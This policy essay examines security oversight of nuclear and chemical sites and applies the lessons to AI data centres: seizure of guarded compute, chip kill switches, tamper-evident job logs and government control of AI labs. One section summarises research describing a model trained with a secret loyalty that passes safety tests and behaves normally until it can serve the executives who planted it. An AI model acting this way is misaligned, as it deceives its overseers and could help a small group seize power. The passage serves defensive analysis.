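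In August 1999 Congress exempted the worst-case estimates from freedom of information requests and told the government to find a safer way to share them. The government set up at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors who show identification and sign in can read the estimates for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country. The limit doesn't apply to plants that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works. Visitors may take notes but can't photocopy or remove the documents.

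These rules suit residents, who usually want to know about a few nearby plants, although they may have to travel to another city to read a single report. The limit of ten reports a month stops anyone from ranking every plant by the number of people it could kill, because reading 15,000 reports would take 125 years. But it also restricts journalists and researchers who want to compare plants across the country. Visitors may tell others what they have read.

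Officials could still publish totals. In 2003 GAO reported the EPA's finding that 123 plants could each expose more than a million people to toxic gas in the worst case. The figure showed how serious the danger was without naming a target.

The reading rooms still exist, but the less sensitive parts of the plants' reports have gone online and offline several times. The EPA took them off its website after September 2001, launched a searchable tool for them in 2024, and removed the tool in April 2025.

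Residents can learn from the reading rooms what could go wrong at a plant, but not whether its guards could prevent an attack. The 1999 law also required the Justice Department to study how well chemical plants were protected from criminals and terrorists, but the department had not finished by 2003. A federal security inspection programme began in 2007 and lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

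### Weaknesses that companies volunteer

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 lets companies report their weaknesses to the Department of Homeland Security in confidence. Nobody can use a records request to obtain these reports, and regulators can't use them directly against the companies. An official who leaks one can go to prison for up to a year.

Few companies used the scheme at first. A separate GAO audit in 2006 found that the department had received fewer than 300 submissions. The department had not made clear what information it needed, how it would use it or who would see it, so companies had little reason to take the risk.

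The scheme can help the government warn other companies about a shared weakness, but it is a poor way to hold anyone to account. A company decides what to submit, and if it admits that its alarms don't work, officials can't use the admission to punish it. Without that protection, the company might not have reported the problem. Any AI regulator that relied on voluntary reports would face the same tradeoff.

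At least one public body has also tried to use the scheme to withhold an ordinary record. Santa Clara County in California gave the department its digital map of local property, then cited the federal law in refusing to release the map to a free-speech group. In 2009 a state appeals court ruled that the law protects information the department passes on to others, but not a county's own copy of what it gave the department.

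### Peer review between countries

Since 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has offered governments a review of their nuclear security by foreign specialists. The specialists read the country's rules, interview officials, tour sites the host has agreed to show them, and compare what they find with international guidance. The agency has run more than 100 of these missions, including in rival countries. The United States hosted one in 2013 and China hosted one in 2017.

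The host government receives a confidential report and chooses what to publish. Some governments, including Canada's, have released versions without the sensitive details. Others have said little more than that the visit took place. Having that choice makes governments more willing to invite reviewers, but it also lets them publish praise and withhold the rest.

In 2014, 35 governments promised to host peer reviews periodically, but a government that ignores the reviewers' advice faces no penalty. Peer review is therefore most useful to governments that already want to improve, and the sites that most need a review may never get one.

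### Why some schemes worked better

| Scheme | Power to compel | Who tests security | Notice of tests | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC tests up to 2025 | Yes | The regulator | 8 to 12 weeks | Yearly totals, few details by plant | Fines or shutdown |
| Y-12 before the break-in | Officials thought not | Largely the contractors | Up to a year for mock attacks, as of 2003 | Almost nothing | Loss of the contract |
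| Chemical reading rooms | Plants must file reports | Nobody | None | Worst-case accidents, but no verdict on security | Only for not filing |
| Voluntary reports to Homeland Security | No | Nobody | None | Nothing | None |
| IAEA peer review | No | Foreign specialists | By invitation | Whatever the host publishes | None |

The NRC and the Energy Department both worked largely in secret and had the legal means to punish a failing operator. The NRC did better because its own inspectors tested the guards and could insist on repairs before they left. At Y-12, officials relied on contractors to grade themselves and believed they couldn't intervene. Independent testing and the power to act on the results seem to matter more than how much the public knows about each site.

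Surprise matters too, because the NRC's early results show that guards do better when they have months to prepare. The Y-12 test episode shows how easily information leaks. None of these schemes relied on unannounced mock attacks, so nobody knows how much worse the results would have been without warning.

The benefit of making verdicts public is less clear. Nuclear plants improved while the NRC withheld their results, and the verdicts it published before 2001 were often too generous. But publicity helped save the testing programme. The NRC cancelled the tests in 1998 after many plants failed, and reversed its decision only when the press found out. Publicity may therefore do more to keep a regulator inspecting than to get particular security flaws fixed.

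Someone also has to check the regulator. GAO's auditors saw secret details and published reports that criticised the NRC without naming a plant's weak points. The NRC also has its own inspector general, whose *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found the guidance for inspectors unclear.

### What AI facilities have now

Only parts of this system apply to AI companies. The EU can demand answers and impose heavy fines, but it has published no conclusions about any company's defences. Nobody routinely checks the security plans that California's law requires and New York's will soon require. None of these laws provides for a government team to test a data centre's security by trying to get in.

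Companies can hire outside testers, and many probably do. But the companies choose the testers, the scope and the date, and decide what to tell the public. The arrangement at Y-12 was similar, and flattering reports there hid a growing list of broken equipment. The NRC plans something similar after 2028, except that its inspectors will be watching and can still shut a plant down.

An AI regulator could borrow the mock attack fairly directly. Testers would try to reach a server holding a harmless file that stood in for the weights, then get the file out of the building. The regulator would choose the target, pay the testers and keep the date from the guards. Afterwards it could publish whether the company had passed and had made any repairs on time.

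### Where the comparison fails

The NRC can refuse to license a nuclear plant to operate, while no US agency has to approve an AI data centre's guards before it opens. This difference matters more than AI companies being private, since most of the companies that run US nuclear plants are private too, and the worst failure in these examples was at a government-owned site. Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company owns the building, another rents it and a third maintains the servers.

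AI facilities also change much faster than nuclear plants. The NRC first set its design basis threat in 1977 and had revised it only twice by 2003. It tests each plant every three years. If the largest AI site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold between tests on that schedule. Regulators would need to retest a site whenever it gained a major new building or a much more capable model, regardless of when the next test was due.

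Mock armed attacks would cover only part of the danger, because a thief may be able to copy model weights over a network. Even at nuclear plants, 41 of the 61 security findings in 2025 concerned cybersecurity.

Anonymous totals would work badly for such a small industry. When the NRC reports two failed exercises, they could have happened at any of the 18 sites it tested that year. If an AI regulator reported that one of five labs had failed, people would suspect all five, and reporters would soon try to find out which one it was. The regulator would do better to name the company but not the site.

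The hardest problem is that governments and AI companies have not agreed on which attackers a data centre must stop. RAND's five levels could be a starting point, but regulators would have to choose one, and companies would press for a cheaper one, as the nuclear industry did. The SL5 draft plans for a top-priority operation by a foreign state, an enemy that nuclear plants are allowed to leave to the government. AI companies would probably need the government's help to stop such an enemy. If they are not required to stop it, the regulator should say so publicly, because a company could pass every test and still be unable to protect its models from the attackers its neighbours and its government fear most.

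## Who may seize guarded compute, and who would know?

A data centre's guards take orders from whoever employs them. If an invading army, a government or a few executives took control of the site, the walls and access rules that protect it would keep out its rightful owner and any inspector who might report the takeover. Soldiers at the gate would make the news within hours. But a government could order a company to keep a takeover secret, and misuse by the company's own leaders might never be discovered.

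### American chips in the Gulf

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the UAE wanted to take over the site, an instruction to G42, as landlord, might be enough. There is no public sign that it plans to, and doing so would endanger its supply of American chips.

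The finished campus would be worth seizing. In November 2025 the US government let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) calculates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre. At the same ratio, the planned five-gigawatt campus would hold 1.75 million chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) equated one GB200, the previous model, with about 2.5 H100s, so the campus would have nearly three times the computing power of Colossus 2.

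The United States has given up some of its means of preventing misuse of these chips. When the United States and the UAE announced the campus, they agreed on security processes to keep the technology in place, The National (2025) reported. The Commerce Department later made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing those requirements. But in July 2026 the department exempted the UAE government and certain companies from licence requirements for advanced chips, in recognition of the country's support for US security interests, according to The Jerusalem Post. Just Security says that G42 can now buy chips without the earlier security conditions and that the licences' limits on Chinese remote access have also lapsed.

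Just Security's earlier *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that Washington could respond to a breach by withdrawing export licences. Washington can't do that now, because the buyer no longer needs a licence. It could reverse the July rule, but that would mainly stop future deliveries and leave the installed chips where they are. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned. This would give US regulators more authority over the company, though the buildings would still be on Emirati soil.

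Iran also threatens the campus. Emirati officials began revising the plan after the strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites, six people told Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times. The project will probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

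Spreading out and burying the sites would make them harder to bomb, but also harder for American officials to monitor. Satellites show much less of a data centre inside a mountain. The air defences would presumably belong to the Emirati armed forces, so the American companies would depend even more on their host.

Keeping the location of the Stargate UAE campus secret did not hide it from Iran. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which had not previously been public and is near an air base that hosts US troops.

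### Erasing keys and disabling chips

An operator can prepare for the seizure of a site by storing the model weights only in encrypted form and keeping the key in another country. A server fetches the key when it starts work and holds it in memory. If staff raise the alarm, or the server loses contact with the key store for too long, it wipes its memory, leaving the captor with only encrypted data. The site's physical defenses then need to hold only for the few minutes this takes. Local staff should have no way to recover the key, because a captor could force them to use it.

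The method fails if the captor reaches a running machine first and reads the weights from its memory. The method also leaves the chips working, so the captor could use them to run a freely available model or train a new one.

To prevent that, the chips would have to stop working too. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, according to CNN. When the machines reached Chechnya, the people who received them found that they had been locked remotely and reportedly began looking for a way around the lock.

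A remote command could shut down a seized AI chip, but a captor could block it by cutting the network cable. A licence that expires would be more reliable. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) describes a design in which a chip needs a fresh digital licence after a set amount of work. Without one, the chip stops, even if it is disconnected from the network.

The longer a licence lasts, the longer a captor can use the chips. Someone who seized 100,000 H100s just after a 30-day renewal could have time for a training run that reaches the threshold in California's law. A one-day licence would allow only a thirtieth as much computation, but a day-long network failure could then stop every chip.

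Even without a switch, captured chips would lose some of their importance over time. If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a captured site that received no new chips would shrink, relative to the largest site, to an eighth of its original size in 21 months. That gives a host a reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers, but the decline would be too slow to matter much in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

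### The switch as a weapon

Whoever issues the licences can also withhold them from an innocent customer. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says the finished Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. If those agencies came to depend on it, a foreign government that controlled the licences could disrupt much of the Emirati state without using force. Hackers who stole the signing key could do the same. Nvidia raised a similar objection in August 2025, saying that its chips had no kill switches and that adding them would be a gift to hostile actors.

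Governments can also cut off AI services without any switch in the hardware. The US licensing order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide for more than two weeks.

One safeguard is to require several parties to agree before a licence is renewed. Suppose the chipmaker, the operator and the host each hold a key, and any two can renew the licence. No single party could then stop the chips, and a host that seized the site would need one of the others to keep them running. But if the chipmaker and operator are both American, the US government could order both to refuse. The UAE might therefore want a company in a third country to hold one of the keys, while American officials might worry that the UAE could pressure that company.

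Publishing these rules would help deter a takeover, because attackers who didn't know about the licences might expect the chips to work after they seized them. The operator would still need to keep secret where the keys are and how to reach the people who guard them.

### Russia's decree

On 24 August 2026, Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian government take temporary control of a company's property if it decides the company is not protecting an important facility. The grounds include weak defences against drones and delays in repairing damage, according to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026). The federal property agency, or another manager the government chooses, gets every power of ownership except the right to dispose of the property. This control has no time limit, and the government acts on Putin's instructions.

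Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the decree did not mean nationalisation and that the government would use it rarely. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that owners often give too little attention to protecting their sites. Abbas Gallyamov, a former speechwriter for Putin, thinks the real aim may be to make oil companies repair refineries that Ukraine keeps hitting, as ABC News' *Putin issues decree opening door to state control of key sites* (2026) reports.

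The decree covers communications facilities and anything else that officials consider particularly important. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites Russian media reports that it is already affecting data centres, especially those that serve banks and government agencies. Ukraine hit Yandex's three data centres about six weeks after Putin signed the decree. Since delayed repairs are grounds for a takeover, Yandex had another reason to reopen quickly and reassure the public about its supercomputers.

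A government has a fair case for stepping in when an owner leaves a vital site undefended, because the public suffers if the site fails. But the Russian decree lets the government judge both whether the defences are adequate and whether to take over. Few outsiders can check that judgement because the details of the defences are secret. An independent inspector could make it harder to use weak defences as a pretext by publishing whether the site met a known standard, without describing its weak points.

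### US emergency powers

American law gives the president strong powers over industry, but they are much more limited than those in Russia's decree. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other orders, so it could claim computing time ahead of other customers. The act also let the president requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that power to expire.

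Other laws might allow more. A 1948 law on conscription still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. It covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and it is unclear whether that includes rented computing or a copy of a model. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one. A government lawyer might argue that this covers a data centre's network connections, but including the servers would be hard to justify.

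The main limit on a president's power to seize compute comes from a 1952 Supreme Court ruling. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April that year to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On 2 June the Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

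A court could give back a data centre as it gave back the mills, but a government that held the model weights for those 55 days could keep a copy. A court might later forbid the government to use the copy, but someone would first have to discover that it existed. A company could give a court time to act by requiring approval from people outside the building before anyone can copy the weights.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

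The best-known dispute between an AI company and its own government was about how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the limits.

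The government instead tried to shut Anthropic out. In late February and early March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the official record behind these actions as "slim". Government lawyers later described a narrower ban to the court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

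Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

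The Pentagon doesn't want a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model during an operation that relies on it, and the UAE might object to a disabling switch for a similar reason. MeriTalk reported that the same appeals court had refused in April to pause the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

Critics object mainly to the method. The Pentagon could have ended the contract through ordinary procurement channels, but it invoked a law that the administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

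Nobody seized chips or weights in this dispute, and a government is entitled to choose its suppliers. But if it can punish a company for insisting on limits, other companies have a reason to accept its terms without complaint. The public learned about this disagreement because Anthropic refused and went to court, and no lawsuit would have exposed the contract of a company that quietly agreed.

### Insiders with secret capabilities

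In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people, such as soldiers to hold buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one leader, the plotters would need far fewer helpers.

The three researchers describe several ways to reach that point. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. An AI company's executives could train a model with a secret loyalty to them, so that it passes safety tests and behaves normally until it can help them. If other organisations then used the model to write software or control weapons, the executives would have covert influence inside those organisations. A small group could also keep the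 most capable models for itself and use them for hacking, planning or persuasion before outsiders knew what the models could do.

This argument is still about future systems, and nobody is publicly known to have tried to test it. Plotters would still need to control enough weapons, communications and money to overcome resistance, and people might obey them less readily than a computer does. But the argument does show a gap in ordinary security. A rule that two people must approve each sensitive operation stops a bribed technician, but not a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers. An isolated data centre with a small, carefully vetted staff also has fewer witnesses.

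Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to test models for secret loyalties, enforce rules on the models' internal use, and share their capabilities with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Strong security is still necessary because a thief or insider who could tamper with a model's training might plant a secret loyalty in it without the company knowing.

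### One state-run project or several companies

Some people would go further and combine the leading labs into a single project under government control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a technology this dangerous can't be left to oligarchs. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) takes the opposite view. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were open to partial government ownership. That would be a smaller step, since a government can own shares in several rivals without merging them.

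The case for one project rests largely on security. A single project could draw on government expertise and would have fewer separate systems to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five labs has a 10% chance of losing its best model to theft this year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would have a lower risk even if extra attacks doubled its own chance of theft to 20%. It could also slow down to fix a safety problem without worrying that an American rival would overtake it.

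*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions how large these benefits would be. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Forethought, the research organisation that published this paper and *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs, and China might speed up its own work in response. The government could instead require strong security at several companies or help them pay for it.

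A merger would also remove rivals that have the expertise to expose wrongdoing and a commercial reason to offer their models to others. With five labs, a thief can target the weakest, but a leader who misused one lab's model would still face the other four. The leaders of a single project would probably also work closely with the government that was supposed to check them. Five companies offer less protection, however, if one president can give orders to all of them.

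Supporters of a single project can reply that a public body, unlike a private lab, would answer to Congress and an inspector general. It could also let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought thinks such arrangements would help, but warns that they would depend on policy instead of competition, so leaders could drop them more easily. It is very uncertain about the whole question, but its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

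The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual precedent. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but the project does illustrate the problem with oversight. In June 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating wartime spending, asked about one of the project's enormous plants, but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He learned the full story only after becoming president in 1945. Yet the secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's main laboratory, from passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

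### Facts that would expose a takeover

Most of the facts useful to outsiders asking who controls a data centre concern authority and records. An operator could publish some of both without disclosing its floor plan or defences.

| Fact | Warning sign | What the public could see | What should stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a large job | One person can act alone | The offices involved and how many must agree | Names and login details |
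| How much compute the company uses itself | A large, unexplained move away from customers | A rounded share every three months | Individual projects |
| Records of large jobs | Work that nobody approved | Whether an outside check found gaps | The full log |
| Who can erase keys or disable chips | One party controls the site's future | The organisations and the number that must agree | The people, equipment and key locations |
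| Terms for military or emergency use | A government gains new control | The contract terms, and any orders after a fixed delay | Current operations |

The reported share of compute that a company uses internally would reveal large-scale misuse much better than small-scale misuse. If a company with 100,000 chips raised its own share from 20% to 60%, outsiders would notice and could ask why. A faction that diverted only 1% would have 1,000 chips, but the change could be too small to show up in a rounded figure. If eight chips could run 50 copies of a model at once, a number invented for illustration, the faction could run 6,250 copies. An overseer would need records of who ordered each job to catch this.

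A company's leaders could delete or rewrite a log that only they held. To guard against this, the company can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every hour and send it to several outsiders. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single entry. It reveals practically nothing about the jobs, so the company could publish it. If investigators later obtain the full log, they can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches.

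The method can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nobody left a job out, so an overseer would also need to compare the log with chip records and electricity use, and interview staff who are legally protected if they report wrongdoing. The outsiders who hold the fingerprints should not all answer to the same executive or ministry, because a court, a legislative committee and a foreign partner would be harder to pressure together than three offices of one government.

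Some of these facts could still help an enemy. A rival state might infer from a sudden rise in internal use that a lab was close to automating its own research, which could encourage that state to steal the model or sabotage the site. The lab could avoid this by giving the current figure to vetted overseers at once and publishing it several months later. The delay should be fixed in advance, because officials who had just taken control of a company would otherwise have a strong reason to extend it. The overseers would also need the power to act before publication, since a small group could do a great deal with a frontier model in those months.
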